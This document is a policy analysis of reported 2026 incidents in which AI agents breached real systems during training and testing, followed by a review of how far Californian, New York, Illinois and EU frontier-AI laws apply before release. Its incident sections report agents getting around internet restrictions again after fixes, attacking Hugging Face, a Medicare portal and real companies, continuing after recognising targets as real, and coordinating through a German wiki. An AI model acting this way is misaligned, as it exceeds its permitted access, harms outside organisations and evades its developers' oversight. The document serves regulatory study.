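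Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, using AI tools that sort through its security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company rebuilt machines and replaced credentials, but found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It reported the attack to the police without knowing whose agents were responsible.

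OpenAI received a security alert about its own systems on 19 July, connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and announced this on 21 July. The public learned of the attack five days after it began, and learned who was responsible after ten. By then, 56 days had passed since an agent first reached the internet without permission. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

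Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff used an open-weight model on their own machines instead. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for giving defenders wide access to AI, since safeguards meant to stop attackers slowed a victim's response.

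### Intrusions during Anthropic's tests

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began checking its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had got into real systems belonging to three organisations.

In each exercise, the model was instructed to find a piece of secret information on a fictional network and was told that it had no internet access. It did have access, because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

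Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a made-up company that happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company instead and obtained credentials and access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In every run, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but it continued.

Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software on a public site for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. Early in the run, the model's reasoning described such an action as "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then wrongly concluded that the internet it could see was simulated.

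In the remaining case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after its reasoning identified the target as real. Anthropic notes that this was the newest of the three models and that the pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better. Anthropic rightly warns against relying on this pattern, because the three tests differed and nobody had designed them as a comparison.

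Anthropic had identified all three incidents by 24 July. On 27 July it notified two of the affected organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusions, but it had not yet reached the third. It told the public on 30 July. The earliest incident was in April, so the public learned of it 91 to 120 days later. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

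OpenAI has disclosed a similar mistake in tests run by an outside organisation, where a misconfigured environment let its models reach the public internet.

### The Medicare portal and a German wiki

The Australian case took much longer to reach the authorities than the attack on Hugging Face. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent looking for figures on Australian health spending got around access restrictions on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government website.

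Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The portal mainly holds statistics. OpenAI said the agent had seen only aggregate health figures and internal file names, and neither the company nor the Australian government found evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

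Investigators also looked at the agent's contact with three other Australian public bodies. *Συναγερμός στην Αυστραλία* ("Alarm in Australia"), a report in the Cypriot newspaper Politis, quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles as saying that these contacts appeared to be normal and to involve public information. He called the breach serious but said its impact was limited.

OpenAI discovered the breach in August, during a wider review it had begun partly because of the attack on Hugging Face. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. Five days later, the agency informed the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September, Australian time, 98 days after the breach (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

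OpenAI said that the breach happened during an internal evaluation, so the agent was not working for a customer. For deciding when duties should begin, this counts as testing inside the developer. It is less clear whether the underlying model was already on sale, because developers also test models after release and neither news report identifies it.

In June, OpenAI's agents also used a German wiki to store information and coordinate their work. The site's administrator noticed and began deleting their pages. Nolan (2026) reports in *Fortune* that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had published a story about it, and that some employees had known for weeks. OpenAI confirmed it in early September, about eleven weeks after the deletions.

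eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* explains why OpenAI handled the two cases differently. OpenAI treated the attack on Hugging Face as a traditional security incident because it had affected the security of OpenAI and other organisations. It regarded the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning that the agents had behaved in ways their developer did not intend. To the wiki's administrator, this distinction probably didn't matter much.

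### The training run of 20 September

On 20 September an agent that OpenAI was training got past a restriction on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reported that OpenAI stopped the training run. By 25 September the company had published an account, in which it reported no damage like that at Hugging Face. The incident is still important because it happened during training, before the model had reached the tests a developer would run for a release.

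### What a release-triggered rule would have caught

The table below compares the main cases. It omits the wiki case because the published accounts don't make clear what OpenAI was doing with those agents.

| Case | Stage | Who noticed first | Time until the public or a government knew | Would a release-triggered rule have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use | No known incident | 42 days until the announcement | Only once the partners had access |
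| Hugging Face | Training, then testing | Hugging Face | 5 days for the attack, 10 for its source | Not to the main model |
| Anthropic's three intrusions | Testing | Anthropic | 91 to 120 days for the earliest | Not to the research model, and perhaps not to the other two |
| Medicare | Testing | OpenAI | 84 days | Only if the model was already on sale |
| 20 September | Training | OpenAI | At most 5 days | No, unless the model had an earlier release |

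A rule triggered by release would not reliably have caught any of these cases in time. The attack on Hugging Face is the clearest example. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first blamed a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol and an "even more capable" pre-release model. That wording suggests the rule would eventually have covered the second model. But OpenAI's August account describes the main model as internal-only and the training runs behind it as not intended for public release, and a duty that begins at release would never apply to a model that stays internal.

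GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Its agents repeated a step of the attack and copied some private test data into a public dataset. If Sol was already on the market, a rule triggered by release could have covered it, but only if the rule's duties also covered OpenAI's later use of the model in its own tests. A rule that required only a check before sale would no longer have applied.

It would also matter which version of the model officials examined. The intrusions came from models that Anthropic was testing without the safeguards it adds for the public. Anthropic believes those safeguards would have blocked the intrusions. If that is correct, an inspector could have examined the finished product and correctly found that it behaved properly.

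Rules triggered by release usually require testing, and several of these intrusions happened during tests. A law that requires more hacking tests before release, but does not require developers to contain them, could lead to more intrusions. Anthropic concluded that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system in which its models run. A duty to contain tests would have to apply before testing begins.

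### The case that trial and error worked

Someone who favours trial and error could conclude from the same events that this approach worked. Nobody is known to have been injured. The Medicare agent reached statistics rather than medical records, and Hugging Face found its public models untouched. In Anthropic's review, about one run in 23,500 got into a real system.

The companies also appear to have learned. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement and had found its own incidents by the following day. OpenAI locked away the weights of the main model involved, isolated its tests more strongly and used more computing power to monitor its agents. Both companies paused some work. In September, OpenAI found and disclosed a problem within days, whereas in the spring its agents had been reaching the internet for weeks before the company understood what was happening.

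This pattern of small failures leading to repairs fits Wildavsky's account of trial and error. A strict rule in 2025 might have made testing so expensive that developers did less of it, and the same weaknesses could have appeared later in more capable models.

This argument is reasonable, and it is strongest for the misconfigured tests. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It says the models were doing the task they had been given, and that it saw no evidence of any of them pursuing a goal of its own. Even without a law, its staff can check internet connections before a test and tell the model clearly which systems it may attack.

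But misconfiguration does not explain the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, then did so again after the security team made repairs. Even when a set-up mistake is to blame, the owner of a database suffers the same intrusion. Safety rules for factories and power stations are also largely about operational failures.

The limited damage is also less reassuring because it depended partly on luck. The agents at Hugging Face obtained credentials for databases, code and cloud services in four regions, but they were trying to satisfy a test and had little use for what they had taken. A hostile intruder with the same access might have done much more damage. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot".

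The argument is weakest on how quickly people learned of the errors. The mistakes of 2026 were bearable, which meets one of Morone and Woodhouse's two conditions, but clear information about them often arrived late. The Australian government did not hear about one for 84 days, and two of the organisations in Anthropic's tests knew nothing until Anthropic told them.

Much of what was learned also began when Hugging Face noticed an intruder. OpenAI's wider review, which uncovered the Medicare breach, was partly a response to that attack, and Anthropic began a review because of OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI's alert of 19 July concerned its own systems, so the company might have discovered the attack anyway. Nobody can tell how much longer the April intrusions would have stayed hidden if OpenAI had not discovered the attack.

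The German wiki was a missed chance to learn. The agents were using it in June, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and its administrator could see that something was wrong. If OpenAI had recognised the problem and made it public then, other developers could have checked their tests sooner, and companies such as Hugging Face would have known what to look for.

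## Checking what present law covers before release

A rule that applied only from release would not have covered most of the events of 2026, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on frontier models with at least some duties that can apply before release. How far such a law reaches depends on whom it covers, which act triggers each duty, whether it exempts research, what developers must report, and who enforces it. Ordinary words such as "deploy" and "incident" have narrow meanings in these laws, so the definitions need the closest reading.

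### California's SB 53

New York and Illinois later adopted much of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later rounds of training. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started training one and intends to use that much computing power. A company can therefore come under SB 53 months before it has a model to release.

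Most of the duties that matter before release apply only to a "large" frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. A company that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing would not qualify. It could train the most capable model in the world and use it internally every day, and California law would require only that it report serious incidents and be honest in any statements it makes about catastrophic risk from that use.

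SB 53 includes a release-triggered rule that requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model. The report must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate the model does not count.

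A large developer has other duties that apply before release. It must publish a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the security of unreleased model weights, the risks of internal use, and how the company reviews its safety measures when deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public cannot obtain these summaries under the state's public records law.

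Under SB 53, the developer writes its own framework, and the law sets no safety standard that a model must meet before staff may use it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill's approach "very light-touch". But a large developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law, and can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can bring a case. The law has no general exemption for research.

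### Which incidents count in California

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The California Legislature listed four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
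- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

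SB 53 was in force during the intrusions of 2026, but probably none of them met this definition. Nobody is known to have been injured, and no published account describes damage close to a billion dollars, so only the item on deception could plausibly apply. The attack on Hugging Face is the best candidate, because OpenAI's agents got around its restrictions again after the security team had tightened them. An official would still have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI, rather than just found a way out, and that the episode demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's incidents are weaker candidates, because a mistake in the set-up had given the models internet access.

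The 15-day deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. An OpenAI agent breached the Australian Medicare portal in June, and OpenAI found out in August. Even if the breach had counted as a critical safety incident, OpenAI's 15 days would have started in August.

### What New York and Illinois added

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the state's original RAISE Act in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought the Act into line with California's, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's commentary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the text of the amendment, uses California's 10^26 and $500 million thresholds, its definition of "deploy" and its four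 kinds of incident. It also requires a framework and regular summaries on internal use.

The largest difference is that a large developer must file a disclosure statement with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, so the requirement applies before release and even before training. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but the Act's list of required contents does not include a description of the company's models. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

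New York developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of concluding that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it has. They need the new office's agreement to follow any schedule for the internal-use summaries other than every three months, whereas a California developer can choose its own. The office can also write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so officials may be able to fill some gaps without a new statute. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

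The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York State. It exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. The exemption does not cover commercial laboratories, even if they call their work research.

Illinois followed on 7 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law also gives developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, in this case to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. According to another law firm's commentary, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and the maximum penalties are the same as in New York.

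Illinois added an outside check. Each year, a large developer must hire an independent auditor to check whether it has complied with the parts of the law on its framework, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor must be able to see unredacted versions of what the company has published. The audit could reveal that a company had ignored its own framework while using a model internally, but possibly not until many months later.

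### The 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in the US Senate on 29 September 2025. It looks stronger than the state laws because the Department of Energy could ask for a developer's code, training data and model weights, while the state laws require only summaries. Developers of advanced AI systems "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" would have to hand over these materials whether or not they had released anything.

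The bill's weakness is its enforcement. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that the bill enforces its requirements by banning developers from deploying a system without complying, and that it defines "deploy" as providing access "outside the custody of the developer". So the ban has no effect on a company that keeps its model in-house.

A company that hopes to sell its model still has a reason to cooperate early, because officials could otherwise delay its launch. The bill would therefore work best on ordinary commercial products and least well on models like the main one in the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI described as internal-only.

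### Early notice in the European Union

The EU AI Act places its heaviest model-related duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or the provider learns that it will. Developers reserve computing power for large training runs well in advance, so they will often have to give notice before training ends.

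Under Article 52, officials in Brussels can learn that a model exists, or soon will, months before anyone can buy it, but they won't learn from this alone how the developer's staff will use it. None of the American state laws has an equivalent to Article 52. New York's office will know which companies are developing frontier models, but a company need not report that it is training a particular one.

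Providers of these models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which is voluntary to sign. Kwon and Casper explain that signatories agree to assess risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development, and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model.

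The Code gives signatories two days to file a first incident report for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. A cybersecurity breach can be reportable even if no one is hurt, so the Code fits the intrusions of 2026 better than California's definition does.

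Officials get much less detail about a model before its release. A signatory must submit its Model Report, which contains test results and describes what the model can do, when it places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper note that for an internal model, officials mainly receive the company's Safety and Security Framework, which the Code defines as a "high-level description" of its processes. The Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models and can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

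### Whether the EU Act reaches purely internal use

All of these European duties apply only if the Act covers the model. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers a model that its developer uses only in-house. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls this an open question.

The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is the working product built around it. Article 2 covers companies that place systems on the market or "put them into service", but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. On the plainest reading, a model that never leaves its developer is outside the rules for models.

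Kwon and Casper, drawing on earlier work by Pistillo, set out how the Act could still cover models used only inside a company. Article 3(11) defines putting a system into service to include supplying it for the company's "own use". A developer that connects a model to its files and software tools and gives it to staff has arguably done this. According to Recital 97, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act, a model should count as placed on the market if its provider builds it into such a system. Since staff rarely use a bare model for serious work, most models in internal use would then come under the Act.

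The best argument against this reading comes from the same recital. Its next sentence excludes a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Recitals guide interpretation and do not create rules, but it would be odd for a court to rely on one sentence and ignore the next.

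The answer may therefore depend on what staff do with the model. A model that only drafts memos for the personnel department is probably excluded. It is harder to call a model inessential if it writes most of the software the company sells. Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026.

The Act also has two exemptions for research:

- Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think this covers things like a model built for safety experiments. They argue that using AI to speed up the development of commercial models should not qualify, because that research is aimed at a product.
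- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service. Kwon and Casper read it as covering only the work that comes before any use, including internal use. Once staff depend on a model for real work, they suggest, the exemption no longer helps.

Article 2(8) is a serious obstacle to applying the Act to the incidents of 2026, because several of them happened during tests. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act's definition of that phrase is designed for deliberate trials and does not fit well when a test reaches the internet by accident.

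Location is a further difficulty, because the definition in Article 3(11) concerns own use in the Union, and most frontier developers do much of their work in the United States. The Act can also apply when people in the Union use a system's output, which might cover an American model that writes software for European customers. It would be hard to argue that this rule covers an experiment in San Francisco whose results stay inside the company.

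The case for coverage is reasonable for a model that staff use every day to build products for Europe, but much weaker for a research model that exists only in tests. If the developer intends to sell the model in Europe, the dispute mostly affects when the developer's duties begin, and Article 52 suggests that at least one can begin before release. If the developer never intends to sell it, the dispute is over whether the Act's rules for models apply at all. A government that relies on the Act to cover such models is relying on an argument no court has tested.

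### Three gaps in the laws

Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in the laws and proposals of 2025. Illinois passed its law later, but copied enough of the earlier text that the law has most of the same gaps.

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews its safety measures when deciding to use a model "extensively internally", but the law never defines "extensively", so the requirement's scope is unclear. The word could refer to the number of staff, the amount of computing power, or how far the company depends on the results. A developer could regard several weeks of use by a few hundred engineers as a trial rather than extensive use. New York and Illinois use the same words, although New York's office could try to define them in its rules.

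The laws also rely on fixed reporting dates, while developers keep changing their internal models. SB 53's summaries of internal-use risk are normally due every three months. Kwon and Casper describe a developer that assesses a model in January, then trains it further and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the model may be able to do much more, although no single change seemed large enough to report. The European Code handles this better because signatories must update a Model Report when a model's abilities change materially, for example through access to new tools. However, the provider decides whether a change is material.

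Regulators still lack information. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, officials could obtain code and weights "on request", but they would first have to know whom to ask and what to ask for. Customers, journalists and rivals draw attention to a released model, but an internal one may go unnoticed. Kwon and Casper call this a circular problem because officials need information to establish their authority over a company, and need that authority to obtain the information.

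New York's disclosure statement partly solves this circular problem by telling officials which companies to ask. California's SB 53 instead protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Kwon and Casper note that New York's RAISE Act has no such protection. Employees can report only what they have noticed, and California's special protections do not cover most of a developer's staff because they do not work on these risks.

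### One model over sixty days

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on day 0 and gives it to staff on day 10. On day 30 the model escapes the developer's control and attacks a hospital's computers, injuring a patient. The developer discovers this the same day, after the danger has passed, and releases the model on day 60.

The table applies to a large developer that operates in all three states, has signed the European Code and always planned to sell the model in Europe. It includes every provision of the state laws, though the last will not take effect until 2028, and treats the Hawley-Blumenthal bill as if Congress had passed it.

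| Day | California | New York | Illinois | European Union | 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By day 0 (training ends) | Framework published | Framework published and disclosure statement filed | Framework published and annual audits under way | Article 52 notice given within two weeks of knowing that the model would pass the threshold | Code, data and weights on request |
| Day 10 (internal use) | Review under the framework if use is "extensive"; summary at the next quarterly date | Same as California | Same as California | Continuing risk assessment under the Code, if the Act already applies | No new duty |
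| Day 30 (incident) | Report by day 45 | Report by day 33 | Report by day 33 | First report by day 35 as a cybersecurity breach, if the Act already applies | Materials still only on request |
| Day 60 (release) | Transparency report | Transparency report | Transparency report | Model Report and technical documentation | Release banned if the developer has not complied |

Few of the duties give an official new information between day 10 and day 30. The quarterly summary is the most likely to do so. If its due date is equally likely to fall on any day in a 91-day quarter, it has a 22% chance of falling in the 20 days between the start of internal use and the incident, and a 55% chance of falling in the 50 days before release. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for 42 days before announcing it, so a quarterly date would have had a 46% chance of falling in that period. Even then,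 the developer has to summarise only the assessments it has made, which might not yet include one for the new model.

The day 30 row would be very different if no patient had been injured. If the model had only copied private files from the hospital, the incident would probably not have met the states' definition, and the three state reports would disappear from the table. The European report might remain, because a serious cybersecurity breach can count under the Code. A state official might then hear nothing about the model until the transparency report on day 60, when the model is already on sale.

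If the developer decides on day 59 to keep the model in-house, the day 60 row no longer applies either. The state frameworks and quarterly summaries would still apply. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's penalty would not, and whether the European duties applied would depend on how internal use is interpreted, which is unsettled.

### What is in force in December 2026

According to the dates in the laws, only the European and Californian rules are fully in operation in December 2026. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine their providers a year later. Providers of models that were on the European market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but these are separate from the rules for frontier models.

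California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so neither its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents nor its disclosure statement requirement applies yet in December.

The Illinois law takes effect on the same day as New York's, but the General Assembly delayed the framework and the annual audit, the law's most distinctive requirement, until 1 January 2028. It set no later date for transparency reports, internal-use summaries or incident reports, so these appear to start in 2027. During that year, a large developer in Illinois would have to summarise risk assessments made under a framework that the state does not yet require, though the developer will probably already have one because California requires it.

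The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is not in force. After its introduction it went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and Congress has not enacted it.

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report anonymised information each year about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The first report should give some idea of how many incidents developers reported in the law's first year. A low number would be hard to interpret, because intrusions like those of 2026 may not have counted as critical safety incidents.

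## Choosing when duties begin

A duty cannot apply until someone can tell that its trigger has occurred. For their triggers, the American state laws combine computing power with revenue, while the European Union relies mainly on computing power. Lawmakers could also use a developer's research spending, an ability that testers have measured, an ability that the developer expects, or the day staff start using a model for real work.

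In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a working group that Governor Newsom asked for advice proposed judging triggers by when their values become known, how easily people can measure them, and whether outsiders can verify them. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, commented on the group's draft and added that a trigger should track the risk closely and be hard to evade. The table applies these tests to six triggers.

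| Trigger | Known before training? | Who can check it | How a developer could avoid it | What it wrongly includes or misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, as an estimate | The company that runs the data centre | Build on an existing model, or leave some work out of the count | Includes large harmless models; misses small, efficient or specialised ones |
| Revenue | Yes, from last year's accounts | Auditors and tax officials | Put the laboratory in a separate company | Includes big firms that barely work on AI; misses rich laboratories with no sales |
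| AI research spending | Yes, including plans | Auditors who can see internal accounts | Split the spending up or relabel it | Includes costly work that is harmless; misses dangerous models that are cheap |
| Measured capability | No | Outside testers with access to the model | Test badly or not at all | Misses any ability that nobody tested for |
| Forecast capability | Yes, as a prediction | Outside experts, who can check the method | Forecast low | Errs in both directions |
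| Start of internal use | Only as a planned date | Staff, and anyone who can read the access logs | Call the use a trial | Includes trivial uses; misses theft and harm during training or tests |

The triggers a developer knows with some confidence before training are poor indicators of danger. Measured capability is the best indicator, but it is available only after the model exists.

### Counting computing power

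Developers estimate the computing power for a training run when they budget for it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, describes two ways to measure it. The first uses the number of chips, their speed, how long they ran and how much of their capacity was used. The second uses the size of the model and the amount of training data. A standard language model that uses all its weights needs about six operations per weight for each token, a unit of text slightly shorter than a word. A model with a trillion weights that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or 10^26. An inspector can compare the two results and investigate if they differ greatly.

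*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises four ways Pistillo and Villalobos identified for developers to stay below the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model they already have, or letting the model use more computing power when it answers. The last needs no extra training. Ansari suggests that an ability that requires 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a model that tries many times or reasons at length.

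OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, had already shown the problem. This small model, trained to reason before answering, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and programming, though training it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. Specialised models can also fall below the threshold. The protein model discussed in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) took 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold. The Commission could still bring it under the heavier duties, but officials would have to decide that case individually.

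How to count the computing power used in training is open to argument, because training runs fail and restart, and developers use one model to write training material for another. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that if the rules exclude repeated computation and abandoned branches, developers could leave substantial parts of their work out of the count. Developers would economise even without a law to avoid, because computing power costs money and, as Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out, anyone who can get the same result with less of it will.

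Arnold and Bernardo accept much of this but still prefer computing power to measures of company size. They point out that if two models use the same computing power to answer a question, the one with more training tends to do better. Most developers will also know whether they are above or below the threshold, because models often differ in computing power by a factor of ten or more.

That is a good argument for using the threshold to decide which developers to examine, but not for using it to decide what they may do. The California Report recommends compute thresholds only as an initial filter that takes little effort to apply, if governments use them at all, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that they should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions.

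### How a fixed threshold decays

A fixed threshold also covers less over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. Suppose an ability first appears in a model that took *C* operations to train, and efficiency improves *g*-fold each year. After *t* years, a developer needs only *C*/*g*^*t* operations. The requirement reaches a threshold *T* when

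*t* = log(*C*/*T*) / log(*g*).

If the ability first needs 5 × 10^26 operations and the threshold is 10^26, the requirement has to fall fivefold to reach the threshold. This takes about 18 months if the yearly improvement is 3-fold, and about 11 months if it is 6-fold. After that, a developer can build a model with the same ability without coming under the law.

The 3-fold rate is close to the best-known estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to fourteen months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. The threshold in the example would last about 33 months at the slowest of these rates and 12 months at the fastest. The 6-fold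 rate is just above this range. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the rate had risen to about 4-fold, at which the threshold would last 14 months.

Even this range may be too narrow. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) attributed most of the gains they could explain to a single change, the adoption of the transformer design, and found that its benefit grows with model size. If progress depends on rare changes like that one, a yearly average is a poor predictor of the next two years. These studies also measure how well models predict text, and the computing power needed to break into a network or design a pathogen may fall at a different rate.

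A fixed compute threshold covers more models over time because developers keep training larger ones. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. The law could therefore cover many ordinary models while missing a dangerous one trained with less compute.

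Lawmakers could instead define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect a threshold set at a tenth of that run to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, and Erben and colleagues likewise recommend using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Officials could keep up with that many. However, a relative threshold would stop covering a model once somebody trained a large enough successor, even though the older model would be no safer than before.

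A decaying threshold still has some use. In the example, it covers the first developer to reach the ability. If that developer must report what it finds, everyone else has one to three years before the ability can appear in a model below the threshold. They could use that time to repair software or train hospital staff. They would have less time if someone stole the weights, or if developers reached the ability by giving smaller models more computing time per task.

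### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) think lawmakers should try to identify the companies that build dangerous models rather than the models themselves. The sample rule in their Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. They present the figure as an illustration and estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier.

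Their case depends partly on risks that a rule about models would miss because they aren't properties of any single model. A company might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if a highly capable agent that lacks knowledge of pathogens works with a weaker model that has that knowledge.

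They compare medicines with banks. A drug keeps the same composition after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to approve each drug. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight because of something the bank does, so governments supervise the bank. Frontier developers are more like banks, since they change their models constantly. Under a rule about models, lawyers have to decide when an altered model counts as a new one. A rule about companies could avoid this question by requiring each developer to report at regular intervals on any major new ability in anything it is training, storing or using.

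Two objections worry Ball and Ramakrishnan. The first is that companies could split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this trick in banking and labour law, and that it would be easy to spot among so few firms. The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities could spread to companies that spend far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their rule would then be inadequate and that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier, though they think the leading firms would still need their own rules.

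The California Report came out shortly before the Carnegie paper and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It cautions against generic thresholds based on the developer, because small organisations can build influential and risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed. Such thresholds can also cover very large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

Part of this criticism does not apply to the Carnegie proposal, which counts only spending on advanced AI. An oil company that buys a chatbot for its staff would not qualify. The point about DeepSeek still holds, since an efficient developer might build a model close to the frontier for well under $1 billion.

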